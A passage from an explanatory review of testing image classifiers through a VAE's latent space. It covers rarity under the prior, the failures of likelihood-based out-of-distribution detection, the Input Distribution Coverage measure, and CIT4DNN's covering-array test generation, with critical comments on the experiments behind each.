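Random testing can avoid this waste. Under a standard normal prior, the direction of a latent vector is independent of its length, so the tester can pick a random direction, pick a cumulative probability $u$ from the permitted ranges, and set the length to $F_k^{-1}(u)$. Every draw then lands in one of the zones. However, this method doesn't guarantee that the tests will cover every combination of latent values the tester wants.

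### Rare in the model, in the data and in the world

The radius measures how rare a latent vector is under the prior, but testers usually care how often the network will receive inputs like the one the vector produces. The training data links the two, though its distribution may differ from both the prior and the distribution of inputs in use.

Suppose a company records driving videos in a dry region but sells its cars in a wet one. Rain will be rare in the data even though it is common in use. If the company also adds hundreds of staged near-collisions, the data will make these seem far more common than they are on the road. A VAE trained on these videos would reproduce both distortions even if it fit the data perfectly.

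If the fit is good, inputs that are rare under the prior are also rare in the data, but this is hard to check far from the centre of the distribution. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the two zones above should contain about six of them. The decoder has very few examples to learn from there, so its output is largely extrapolation. Dola and colleagues expect that sampling too far from the centre will produce images that no longer resemble the training data.

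When the prior fits the data poorly, the two differ everywhere. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a simple example in which the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at 0, so the model would give values near 0 the highest density even though they are highly unusual in the data.

Dola and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2023 with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They divided each latent dimension into 20 intervals of equal probability under the prior. In one dimension, nine of the intervals contained no images, although together they hold 45% of the prior probability. Part of the gap arises because they represented each image by the mean of its code and ignored the random spread around it. Still, a point in one of these intervals may be ordinary under the prior and have no real image near it.

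The opposite error is to leave out images that do occur. In 2024 the team checked how many real images had at least one generated image close by, as measured by a standard image-recognition network. The share was 90% for TaxiNet, a set of runway images, but only 27% for Udacity, a set of pictures from a driving simulator. If a model seldom or never produces most of the real images, its prior is a poor guide to which of them are rare. (Udacity was also the only one of five datasets on which rarer inputs did not lead to more failures.)

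Some latent dimensions carry no information, like the sixth dimension in the dSprites example. A value of 6 in such a dimension puts the latent vector in the outer zone but has no effect on the decoder's output, so the image may be ordinary. Counting these dimensions can also misclassify real images. Their mean codes are close to zero in these dimensions, so the expected radius grows while the measured one stays the same, and ordinary images can fall below the inner radius. Dola and colleagues therefore identify these dimensions after training and leave them out.

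### Does a high likelihood mean a familiar input?

Given these problems, a tester might skip the latent space and use the generative model to compute the finished image's likelihood, which is a probability density. For a long time, researchers expected this likelihood to be low for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher likelihoods to images unlike its training data than to new images of the kind it was trained on. They trained Glow, whose exactly reversible decoder makes the likelihood easy to calculate, on the photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. They compared new CIFAR-10 images with the house numbers in SVHN. CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN 2.389, where a lower number means a higher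 likelihood. Over the 3,072 values in each image, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, so the typical density of a house number was about $2^{3300}$ times as high. Images of a single flat colour had an even higher likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension. VAEs also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. Despite the likelihoods Glow assigned to house numbers, it never generated an image that looked like one.

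Nalisnick and colleagues explained that the two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less, so the house numbers fall within the range of the photographs. Making images greyer also raised their likelihood.

In one experiment, they built a version of Glow in which the likelihoods of two images can differ only through the densities of their latent vectors. Images of house numbers still received higher likelihoods than the photographs. Since the prior was a standard normal, the latent vectors of the house numbers must have been closer to the origin, on average. An unfamiliar image can therefore have an unusually small radius, so there is good reason to set an inner limit on the radius as well as an outer one.

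In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues turned this idea into a test that flags a group of inputs if its average log-likelihood is too far above or below the average for the training data. For a standard normal, this amounts to setting a minimum and maximum radius. The test caught several of the earlier failures, but its success on the same pair of datasets varied widely between types of model.

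Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the models instead. We would not expect to find a house number in CIFAR-10 however many images we drew, so a correct model would give it a likelihood of zero. They also prove that no test based on a single input can beat chance against every possible kind of unfamiliar data. For example, a test based on the radius would accept a set of latent vectors that all pointed in the same direction, as long as their distances from the origin had the right spread.

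*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) shows how a model can give unfamiliar images a high density and still never generate them. Its example has two clusters in three dimensions, one spread over a flat sheet and the other along a line. Suppose both are 1 unit wide in the directions they spread and 0.0001 units thick in the others, and the line receives one sample in 1,000. The density at the centre of the line is then about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, because the line has so little volume. Simple images resemble the line, since they can vary in fewer ways. Combining the likelihood with an estimate of how many ways an image can vary detected unfamiliar images as well as or better than the best existing methods for the same models.

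Better generative models will not necessarily solve the problem. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models spotted unfamiliar data at least as well as fully trained ones, and usually better. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), detection improved steadily as the researchers made a model fit its data worse.

Latent-space testing avoids much of this trouble. It tests only images that its own decoder generates, and it defines rarity by the probability of a whole zone instead of the density at a point. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) raises a more basic objection. It proves that a standard normal distribution in two or more dimensions can be rearranged so that an ordinary point and an outlier swap places while the distribution stays the same. An image could therefore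 be rare in one VAE's latent space and ordinary in another's, even if both VAEs generate exactly the same range of images.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that such a rearrangement does not change the probability of a given set of images. But many different sets have a probability of 0.000099, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the one that a particular VAE puts at an unusual radius. Their swap is contrived, and training probably tends to produce smoother arrangements in which similar images stay together. A tester could measure how much the choice of model matters by training several VAEs on the same data and comparing the radii they give to the same images. In 2024, Dola and colleagues trained three types of VAE for each dataset but used only one to generate their rare tests.

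## How can a latent space measure what a test set has covered?

A VAE's encoder maps each input to a latent vector, so a tester can check which parts of the latent space a test set reaches. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes the latent space in such methods as a stand-in for an input specification. The VAE learns from the training data how inputs vary, and the tester does not need to look inside the network under test.

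### The first proposal

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020) introduced this way of measuring coverage in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*. They divided each latent dimension into a few sections of equal probability under the prior, then counted how many combinations of sections, one from each dimension, contained at least one test. If a dimension controlled stroke thickness, three sections would roughly correspond to thin, medium and thick strokes.

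The experiment used a VAE with eight latent dimensions, trained on MNIST. Each dimension was divided into three sections, which makes $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations. The test images came from EMNIST, a larger collection with 28,000 images of each digit. Images of a single digit covered between 14% (ones) and 30% (fours) of the combinations, while all ten digits together covered 84%. Neuron coverage stayed between 73.3% and 73.5% whether the tests contained one digit or all ten, so it could not be used to detect that nine digits were missing.

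Byun and Rayadurgam also measured how strongly the covered items were associated with the digit shown, on a scale from 0 to 1. The association was 0.83 for latent combinations, 0.42 for neuron boundary coverage and 0.13 for neuron coverage. This was a fairly easy test for latent combinations, since a VAE tends to put different digits in different regions.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions. One VAE that Dola and colleagues later used for CIFAR-10 has 63 informative dimensions. With 20 intervals in each, there are $20^{63}$ combinations, or more than $10^{81}$, and no test set could cover a noticeable share of them. Byun and Rayadurgam anticipated this problem and suggested counting combinations of only a few dimensions at a time, but left that to future work.

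Dola and colleagues list three other problems with the proposal. It keeps latent dimensions that carry no information. It counts combinations that lie too near the origin or too far from it to occur in practice. It also counts unrealistic images toward coverage, because an encoder produces a latent vector for any image, including static.

### Input Distribution Coverage, step by step

Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), which Dola and colleagues published in 2023, addresses all four problems. It begins by filtering out out-of-distribution inputs.

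Most of the experiments that needed a filter used Likelihood Regret. It calculates an image's likelihood under a VAE, trains the encoder a little further on that one image, and measures how much the likelihood improves. The improvement is much larger for unfamiliar images, because the encoder already handles familiar ones well. This avoids relying on the raw likelihood, which can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. The tester sets the threshold by trying the filter on images from other datasets.

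The encoder then processes the remaining inputs, and IDC keeps only the mean of each code.

Next, IDC drops the dimensions that carry no information, which Dola and colleagues call noise dimensions. Their KL penalty, averaged over many inputs, is close to zero. In the dSprites example with six dimensions, the noise dimension had a value of 0.0014, and the others were about a thousand times higher. The team set the cut-off at 0.01 after looking for gaps in the values, and they advise repeating this analysis for new datasets. With this cut-off, one CIFAR-10 VAE kept only 11 of its 64 dimensions.

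IDC also discards any latent vector outside the shell for the chosen target density, such as 0.9999. It then divides each remaining dimension into intervals of equal probability under the prior. With four intervals, the boundaries are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. The intervals span each dimension's whole range, so nobody has to know what the dimension means.

The last step is to count. Instead of combinations across all dimensions, IDC counts combinations of intervals in any $t$ of them:

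$$IDC(T) = \frac{\text{feasible } t\text{-way combinations that the tests } T \text{ contain}}{\text{all feasible } t\text{-way combinations}}$$

With $k$ dimensions and $p$ intervals in each, there are at most $\binom{k}{t}p^t$ combinations. For the VAE with 63 dimensions, 20 intervals and $t = 3$, that is about 318 million, which a computer can handle. Each test contains 39,711 of them, one for every choice of three dimensions.

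A combination is feasible if at least one point with those values lies inside the shell. If all 63 coordinates fall in their outermost intervals, which start at 1.645, the latent vector is at least 13.1 from the origin. The shell for 0.9999 ends at about 10.8, so this combination is infeasible. Because the prior is symmetric, values (a, b, c) that are feasible for three dimensions are feasible in any order, so Dola and colleagues need only 220 checks for ten intervals instead of 1,000.

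The correction changes nothing, though, for three-way coverage with 20 intervals and a density of 0.9999. A point with three coordinates at their outermost values can be as close as 2.85 to the origin, and the shell extends to 5.0 even with four dimensions. The other coordinates can take whatever values keep the point inside the shell. The check would matter for larger $t$ or a thinner shell.

### An example with four tests

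Dola and colleagues illustrate the procedure with four dSprites images and a VAE with ten latent dimensions. One image is entirely black, and the filter removes it. Five of the ten dimensions are noise. The latent vectors of the other three images lie between radii 0.25 and 5.22, so all three count toward coverage.

With four intervals per dimension and $t = 1$, there are 20 values to cover. Three tests could cover at most 15, but these share some values and cover only 11, for a score of 55%. Nine values are missing, and each test can supply five, so two well-chosen tests can cover them. Dola and colleagues picked two latent vectors with the missing values and decoded them into images, which brought coverage to 100%.

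### What the percentage means

The score depends heavily on the settings. Dola and colleagues used three-way coverage in their main experiments because two-way coverage levelled off too early. They chose 20 intervals because no standard test set then scored above 80% with any of their VAEs, which left room to measure improvement. Scores are therefore useful for comparing test sets under the same settings, but a score of 60% alone doesn't show how good a test set is.

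What coverage guarantees also depends on how the dimensions are defined. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains this for the factors used in combinatorial testing of systems that answer questions about images. Two-way coverage requires every pairing of altered image and altered text if those are the two factors, but far fewer tests if the type and strength of each alteration are separate factors. In a latent space, the VAE's training determines the dimensions. Three-way coverage may miss a feature that is spread over four dimensions, but would not miss the same feature in a single dimension.

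Equal-probability intervals also do little to distinguish rare inputs from ordinary ones. With 20 intervals, the top one contains every value above 1.645, which is one draw in 20. The thin, slanted zero at (2.5, −2) therefore counts the same as a much more ordinary one at (1.7, −1.7). A test set could reach 100% coverage without containing any rare inputs. Dola and colleagues suggested measuring coverage only in the zones between two shells, but did not try it in the 2023 paper.

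### Does the score follow the features?

To test whether IDC reflects variety in the images, Dola and colleagues used dSprites, a dataset with known features. It has three shapes, six sizes, 40 angles and 32 positions along each axis, which makes 737,280 combinations. The team used VAEs with five informative dimensions and divided each dimension into ten intervals, giving 10,000 three-way combinations to cover.

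They started with a test set that lacked some values of one feature, then added either images with a missing value or many more images with only the values already present.

In one case, the tests contained two of the six sizes, and the median coverage over ten trainings of the VAE was 60.64%. Adding about 12,000 images of a third size raised it to 70.93%. Adding about 221,000 images of the same two sizes raised it only to 63.16%. Eighteen times as many images had about a quarter of the effect. (Compare this with the activation measures, many of which rose when testers simply added noisy copies.)

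Before coverage levelled off, new feature values gave the larger increase in 585 of 750 comparisons. The difference was highly significant for shape, size and both positions, but not significant for orientation (p = 0.99).

Dola and colleagues attribute this failure to symmetry. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so tests labelled with a new angle often contain no new images. If so, IDC correctly did not count them as added coverage, and the angle labels were misleading. This explanation is plausible, but the team proposed it after seeing the result. Repeating the experiment with only hearts, which have no rotational symmetry, would test it. Another possible cause is that angles form a circle, which a VAE cannot easily represent along a straight dimension.

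The experiment is good evidence that IDC can detect missing features when a few independent features generate the data and the VAE captures them, but photographs fit these conditions much less well.

Dola and colleagues also split the MNIST test images into left-leaning and right-leaning digits. Three-way coverage was 59% for the full set but 36% and 33% for the two parts, though some of this drop must come from having fewer images. For comparison, they calculated the mutation score, the share of deliberately damaged versions of a network that the tests can tell from the original. It was 100% for the full set and 100% and 93% for the parts, so a tester relying on it would hardly notice that one direction of slant was missing.

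### Does higher coverage mean more faults?

Dola and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between IDC and the number of fault-revealing inputs in a test set. The way they built the test sets nearly guarantees this correlation, so it is weak evidence that IDC tracks faults, which has not been shown for activation measures either.

For each latent dimension, they made a sequence of 20 test sets. The first contained all the test images in the first interval, the second added those in the second interval, and so on until the whole test set was included. Adding images cannot remove a failure, and it cannot lower IDC either, a property Kim and colleagues require of any coverage measure. But two quantities that can only rise as images are added will have a rank correlation close to 1 whatever they measure, so the total file size of the images would correlate with the number of failures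 just as well as IDC does.

The experiment shows that failures are scattered across the latent space, so a test set confined to one region would miss failures elsewhere. As the test sets covered new intervals, faults kept appearing without long gaps, both for ImageNet photographs and for the smaller datasets.

Researchers who test ordinary software have faced the same problem. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, proposed comparing measures while accounting statistically for the number of tests. The most direct check for IDC would be to compare test sets of equal size but different coverage.

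*TEASMA*, an independent study by Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2023), comes closer to a fair comparison. They drew random sets of images of many sizes for eight combinations of dataset and network. To avoid counting one weakness many times, they grouped misclassified images with similar features and treated each group as one fault. IDC again had a rank correlation of at least 0.99 with the share of faults found, as did two versions of surprise coverage. The best version of the mutation score reached at least 0.98. The sets were not nested, but they varied in size, and larger sets tend to score higher on all of these measures.

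The researchers then tested whether each measure could predict the share of faults that a new test set would find. They fitted a curve on samples of the training data and applied it to samples of the test data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.09 for the mutation score, 0.17 for distance-based surprise coverage and 0.18 for IDC. IDC's predictions were generally too low for all eight combinations.

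Abbasishahkoo and colleagues explain convincingly why a curve relating coverage to faults will predict too few faults on new images if it is fitted on the training data. IDC is calculated without using the network under test, so an input that the network handles correctly raises coverage as much as one that it gets wrong. Networks make fewer mistakes on their training data, so the same level of coverage goes with fewer faults there than on new images.

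### Comparison with six activation measures

Dola and colleagues also tested how much IDC rises when new kinds of tests are added. They added batches of 1,000 images to each of the standard test sets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The images came from up to nine sources per test set: the tools DeepXplore and DLFuzz, and seven simple alterations such as rotating, blurring or stretching the picture. The out-of-distribution filter removed unrealistic images. This gave 25 coverage increases to compare.

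| Measure compared with IDC | p-value | Was IDC significantly more sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 0.00000003 | Yes |
| K-multisection neuron coverage | 0.00000015 | Yes |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.018 | Yes |
| Surprise coverage (likelihood-based) | 0.005 | Yes |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 0.070 | No |
| Surprise coverage (distance-based) | 0.552 | No |

Dola and colleagues regard an increase below 1% as trivial. IDC rose by less than that in 5 of the 25 cases, distance-based surprise coverage in 8, and strong neuron activation coverage in 19. Neuron coverage always rose less than IDC, but on CIFAR-10, distance-based surprise coverage rose more than IDC for seven of the nine sources.

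The comparison has some weaknesses. The team chose the number of intervals partly to keep IDC from levelling off in this experiment, although they also used the least sensitive VAE for each dataset, which worked against IDC. The 25 cases overlap because each batch was added to the previous ones, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. A larger increase is better only if the new tests add variety, but all nine sources alter pixels, and a slightly blurred copy of an old image adds little. It would be more informative to test IDC on the noisy copies that Yuan and colleagues used to show the flaws in the activation measures.

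### The cost and the choice of models

Nearly all the computing time goes into the out-of-distribution filter. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the Likelihood Regret filter took about three hours because it has to train an encoder separately on each image. Encoding the images and counting the combinations took about one minute with the slowest VAE. Replacing Likelihood Regret with a faster filter, ODIN, cut the whole calculation to 15 minutes.

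If the tests are known to be realistic, the tester can skip the filter. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues skipped it because they used only ordinary test images. They found that IDC was about eight times faster to compute than the mutation score.

The choice of filter also affects the result. Of 2,000 generated CIFAR-10 images, Likelihood Regret accepted 1,686, ODIN accepted 1,628 and a third filter accepted 1,845. At least 217 images therefore counted as realistic under one filter but not another. A strict filter may also reject unusual but valid images, which a tester looking for rare failures most wants to keep.

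The choice of VAE affects the coverage score even more. Dola and colleagues compared four VAEs for each of three datasets, using the same random test sets. The four for CIFAR-10 had 11, 11, 25 and 63 informative dimensions. The Two-Stage VAE gave the highest coverage on every dataset, and the differences between VAE types were statistically significant. A coverage score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which VAE produced it, and a team that switches VAEs has to measure all its old test sets again.

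Dola and colleagues recommend the VAE whose latent vectors best match the assumed prior. This makes sense because a poor match leaves intervals that no realistic test can fill. The Fashion-MNIST VAE had nine such intervals, which made 100% coverage impossible. But the VAEs with the best match also had the most informative dimensions, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A higher score also doesn't prove that a VAE represents the features better.

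A VAE can also miss details that the network under test uses. For the ImageNet experiment, Dola and colleagues shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels to speed up the VAE's training, while the networks under test had been trained on images of 224 by 224, which have 49 times as many pixels. If a network fails because of a fine texture or a small object, IDC could not measure whether the tests vary that detail.

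### Activation coverage and latent-space coverage compared

Latent-space coverage is better suited to finding which kinds of input are missing from a test set. Activation coverage has the advantage of depending on the particular network being tested, but it is hard to interpret. Dola and colleagues see the two as complementary. The table compares them.

| | Activation coverage | Latent-space coverage (IDC) |
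|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Values or patterns of neuron outputs | Combinations of intervals in the latent dimensions |
| Access needed | The inner workings of the network under test, and often its training data | The training data or a VAE trained on them, but not the network under test |
| Unrealistic inputs | They count like any others and can inflate the score | A filter removes them, but it is slow and makes mistakes |
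| Dependence on the tested network | The score can change whenever developers retrain the network | The score is the same for every network, but it changes with the VAE and the filter |
| Known total | Most measures have a maximum, but nobody knows how much of it realistic inputs can reach; Neural Coverage has no maximum | The number of feasible combinations is known, but a poorly fitting VAE can put some out of reach |
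| Blind spots | Which features the tests vary; many measures mistake noise for variety | How the network responds; details the VAE does not encode; differences within an interval, including how extreme a value is |

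## How can tests be generated to cover the rare regions systematically?

Input Distribution Coverage identifies which combinations of latent values a test set lacks. *CIT4DNN* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) turns this measure into a test generator for combinatorial interaction testing (CIT) of deep neural networks (DNNs). The generator builds a test set that contains every feasible combination, and it can confine all the tests to a rare zone.

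CIT4DNN needs only a decoder with a standard normal prior. Dola (2023) therefore points out in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* that a GAN could replace the VAE, though all the experiments used VAEs. CIT4DNN does not run the network under test, so a tester can use the same images for any network trained for the same task.

### Covering arrays

A covering array is a table with one column for each latent dimension and one row for each test. Each cell contains the interval from which the test's value in that dimension is taken. In a t-way covering array, every combination of intervals for any t columns appears in at least one row.

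A generative model of handwritten zeros might have two latent dimensions, slant and stroke thickness, each divided into ten intervals. One-way coverage takes ten tests if each test pairs a slant interval with the thickness interval of the same rank, from lowest to highest. These tests cover every interval, but none has the thinnest stroke and a rightward slant. Two-way coverage takes 100 tests, one for each pair of slant and thickness intervals.

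With only two dimensions, two-way coverage saves nothing. The saving starts with the third. Three dimensions with two intervals each, low and high, have eight full combinations, but four tests contain every pair:

| Test | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low |
| 2 | low | high | high |
| 3 | high | low | high |
| 4 | high | high | low |

The VAE for MNIST has nine latent dimensions, and Dola and colleagues divided each into 20 intervals. Covering every combination of intervals across all nine dimensions would take $20^9$, or about $5 \times 10^{11}$, tests. Three-way coverage requires only the combinations within each set of three dimensions. There are 84 such sets with 8,000 combinations each, or 672,000 in total. Each test covers 84 of these combinations, one per set, so full three-way coverage takes at least 8,000 tests. CIT4DNN achieved it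 with about 14,700.

Adding dimensions increases the number of tests much less than the number of combinations they must cover. The VAE for the house numbers in SVHN has 30 dimensions and 48 times as many three-way combinations as the one for MNIST, but it needed only twice as many tests, because each SVHN test contains 4,060 combinations.

Software testers have long used covering arrays. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four parameter values found more than 90% of software failures. It also warns that a fault may depend on a combination of more values than the array covers, so testers usually add other methods, such as random sampling. The 90% figure may not hold for latent spaces, because the parameters in ordinary software are settings that programmers wrote code to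 handle, whereas latent dimensions are whatever the VAE learned.

### Keeping the tests in the zone

Each row of the array describes a box in the latent space, with one interval per dimension. CIT4DNN accepts a row only if its box overlaps the zone between the chosen inner and outer radii.

The distance from the origin is not a linear function of the coordinates, which makes it awkward for a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions. Dola and colleagues avoid this by working with the squares. If $v_j = z_j^2$, the condition becomes

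$$r_{in}^2 \le v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_k \le r_{out}^2$$

which is linear in the $v_j$. The limits of each interval also become simple limits on $v_j$. A box overlaps the zone if its smallest possible sum is no more than $r_{out}^2$ and its largest is at least $r_{in}^2$.

The array comes from an existing greedy algorithm, AETG-SAT, with this check added. It builds one row at a time, trying to cover as many missing combinations as it can with each, and stops when no feasible combination is missing. Because it chooses each row without considering later ones, the array is usually larger than necessary.

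A target density such as 0.9999 to 0.999999 has two rare zones, one near the origin and one far from it. The published algorithm builds an array for each zone, but the reported test counts do not fit this. In the SVHN latent space, every three-way combination is feasible in both rare zones, so the two arrays together should be about twice as large as the single array for the central 99% of the distribution. Dola and colleagues report 29,717 tests for the rare zones and 29,702 for the central 99%. Their program may skip combinations it has already covered in the other zone, or the experiment may have used only one zone. Readers can check this using the code and trained models, which the software engineering conference ICSE lists as public on its page *Artifact of CIT4DNN* (2024).

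### From a row to an image

Dola and colleagues illustrate the next step with two latent dimensions, a target density of 0.97 to 0.99 and one-way coverage. They consider only the outer zone, between radii 2.898 and 3.255. They divide each dimension at −0.67, 0 and 0.67 into four intervals, numbered from lowest to highest.

The intervals divide the plane into 16 boxes. The four around the origin are infeasible because their farthest corners are only 0.95 from it. The greedy algorithm returns six rows: (1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (4, 4). The middle four already include every interval in both columns, although the paper describes all six as required.

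For the row (2, 4), CIT4DNN draws the first coordinate from between −0.67 and 0 and the second from above 0.67. Suppose it draws (−0.4, 1.5). The radius is about 1.55, which is too small, so the tool notes the signs and asks the solver for squares that satisfy

$$0 < v_1 \le 0.45 \qquad 0.45 \le v_2 \le 10.6 \qquad 8.40 \le v_1 + v_2 \le 10.6$$

One solution is $v_1 = 0.09$ and $v_2 = 9$. Taking square roots and restoring the signs gives (−0.3, 3.0), which lies in the zone. The decoder then turns this latent vector into an image.

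The array guarantees that a solution exists, so this step never fails. But the solver doesn't choose randomly among the points that meet the conditions. If most first draws miss the zone, how the solver selects points partly determines which images the tester sees.

### More tests from the same array

A tester who wants more images can shuffle the columns of the existing array to get another valid one. This works because every column uses the same intervals and the order of the coordinates does not affect the distance from the origin.

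In the example, swapping the columns turns the row (2, 4) into (4, 2) and the point (−0.3, 3.0) into (3.0, −0.3). If the first dimension controls slant and the second controls thickness, (−0.3, 3.0) decodes to a very thick, nearly upright zero, and (3.0, −0.3) decodes to a strongly slanted zero of medium thickness.

Dola shows the effect of rearranging a row with an example from the array for the rare zones of MNIST. The row uses intervals 17, 8, 11, 5, 16, 1, 17, 2 and 15 for the nine dimensions, and eight random rearrangements of it produced eight visibly different images. The paper gives the number of distinct rearrangements as 362,879. Because swapping the two 17s changes nothing, the correct number is 181,440, which is still plenty.

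The first pass already reaches 100% coverage, so the score cannot register the variety that later passes add.

An array depends only on the number of dimensions and intervals, the target density and t. Testers can therefore compute it in advance and reuse it for any dataset whose VAE has the same number of dimensions. (The five VAEs in the experiments had 8, 9, 12, 23 and 30, so none could share an array.)

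### Rare tests with one extreme value

For the row from the MNIST array to produce a rare test, its latent vector must lie in the outer zone, at least 5.952 from the origin. Even if eight of its nine coordinates are as far from zero as their intervals allow, the sixth, which comes from the lowest interval, must be −5.3 or less. Under the prior, a given coordinate is that low about once in 20 million draws.

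Random vectors from the outer zone rarely resemble the row above, which has one of its nine coordinates in the outermost intervals. With 20 intervals, the outermost ones lie below −1.645 and above 1.645, and a random vector from the zone has about four coordinates in them.

CIT4DNN also has to cover about 490,000 combinations that contain no outermost values. A test with four outermost values contains only ten of these combinations, so 16,000 such tests would cover at most 160,000. Many tests must therefore have fewer than four outermost values, and those values have to be more extreme for the test to reach the zone. If a test has only one, that value has to be at least 3.7 away from zero, even if the other eight coordinates are at their limits.

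The tests from the outer zone thus tend to be images with one or two latent features far outside the usual range and ordinary values for the rest. This may be useful because it isolates the effect of a feature. But the network's failure rate on these tests is not an estimate of its failure rate on random inputs from the same zone.

### Are the images realistic?

Dola and colleagues tried three types of VAE and chose the one whose images best matched the real test images. It uses a second VAE to make the latent vectors fit the prior better, and it better balances the two terms in the training objective. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on MNIST was 43, compared with 89 for a basic VAE.

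The researchers then checked whether choosing tests with a covering array makes the images less realistic than drawing them at random from the same VAE. They took 100 samples of 500 images from each method and compared FID, how often the generated images lay close to real ones, and what share of the real images had a generated one nearby. They found no loss of realism on any dataset with either two-way or three-way arrays, and reached the same conclusion when they looked at the images.

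The standard is relative, so CIT4DNN's images are about as good as the VAE's, however good or bad those are. The VAE chosen for the Udacity driving simulator images had an FID of 120.

More importantly, the comparison covered only the central 99% of the distribution. Most random samples also fall there, so it would be surprising if the tests looked much worse. Dola and colleagues did not repeat the measurements for the rare zones, where the decoder has few training examples. The realism result therefore does not apply to the rare inputs that CIT4DNN was designed to produce.

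### Do the tests vary in ways that people recognise?

Covering latent combinations is useful if the resulting images differ in recognisable ways. Dola and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by comparing CIT4DNN with DeepHyperion-CS, a tool that varies features chosen by people.

In *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021) chose the features with the help of three assessors, who looked at 30 MNIST images, proposed boldness, smoothness, discontinuity and rotation, and then rated 600 more images. The researchers looked for a measurement of each feature that agreed with the ratings. They measured boldness by the number of bright pixels (a correlation of 0.67), discontinuity by the gaps between separate parts of the digit (0.90), and rotation by the angle of a line fitted to the digit (0.43). They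 dropped smoothness because the assessors did not fully agree on its meaning and its measurement hardly correlated with the ratings.

DeepHyperion-CS arranges images on a map, a grid whose axes are two of these features. It picks an image from the map, slightly moves a point on the outline of the digit, and measures the features of the result to find its cell. The new image takes the cell if it is empty or if the network comes closer to misclassifying the new image than the old one. Each image's score is the fraction of its altered versions that were added to the map, and the tool picks images with higher scores more often.

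Dola and colleagues used two measures from that work. Filled Cells counts the cells that contain at least one image, and Coverage Sparseness measures how far apart the filled cells are. The team ran both tools ten times and drew maps for all three pairs of features. CIT4DNN took less than two minutes, while DeepHyperion-CS was allotted an hour.

CIT4DNN's rare tests filled more cells than its tests from the central 99%, and the cells they filled were farther apart. The two sets together beat DeepHyperion-CS on both measures. All these differences were statistically significant.

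The comparison favours CIT4DNN in some respects. Zohdinasab and colleagues originally gave DeepHyperion-CS an hour for the digit 5 alone, whereas here it had an hour for all ten digits. DeepHyperion-CS also rejects any altered image that is too far from its seed, to keep the digit recognisable, and this limits how many cells it can reach. CIT4DNN has no such rule, so its images can fill cells even when they no longer look like digits, because they still have some number of bright pixels and some angle. The rare tests may fill more cells because they are more varied, because more of them are malformed, or both. Having people check the images in the newly filled cells would separate these explanations.

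The team also found that variety rises with t and with the number of intervals, and every comparison for Filled Cells was significant. But raising either one also increases the number of tests. A three-way array needs at least 64 rows with four intervals per dimension and at least 8,000 with 20. Two-way arrays had 528 to 832 tests, depending on the dataset, while three-way arrays had more than 13,000. More images will usually fill more cells however the tester chooses them, so a fair comparison would use test sets of equal size.

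### The cost compared with random sampling

In the central 99% of the distribution, random sampling reached full three-way coverage on every dataset, but it needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many tests as CIT4DNN and took seven to ten times as long. On MNIST, random sampling took 137 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for CIT4DNN.

In the rare zones for 0.9999 to 0.999999, random sampling did not reach full coverage on any dataset within the time limit of an hour. CIT4DNN always did:

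| Dataset | CIT4DNN tests | CIT4DNN time | Random draws in an hour | Draws inside the zones | Coverage from random draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16,100 | 74 s | 1.5 billion | 158,000 | 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,400 | 110 s | 1.3 billion | 132,000 | 93% |
| SVHN | 29,700 | 481 s | 543 million | 53,900 | 97% |
| TaxiNet | 15,400 | 64 s | 1.7 billion | 169,000 | 85% |
| Udacity | 26,100 | 312 s | 733 million | 72,500 | 97% |

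Much of this difference in time comes from comparing against a random method that draws from the whole prior. A random method that sets the length of each vector directly could probably produce 158,000 rare vectors in seconds.

The difference in the number of tests would remain. On MNIST, 158,000 random tests inside the zones still missed 12% of the combinations that CIT4DNN covered with about a tenth as many tests. This matters if each test takes a lot of time or effort, for example because a person has to look at every image or the network controls a car in a slow simulator.

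The comparison with random sampling includes coverage and time but not failures, so it does not show whether covering all the combinations reveals more faults than an equal number of random tests from the same zones. This is the most important missing experiment, because the reason to use a covering array in testing is to find faults that random tests miss.

### The comparison with SINVAD

Dola and colleagues counted failures when they compared CIT4DNN with SINVAD, the tool from *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* that searches a VAE's latent space. They used their three classification datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN) and the networks that came with SINVAD. Each tool could run for up to five hours. SINVAD used all five hours in every run on a machine with a GPU, while a single pass of CIT4DNN took less than 15 minutes on a CPU.

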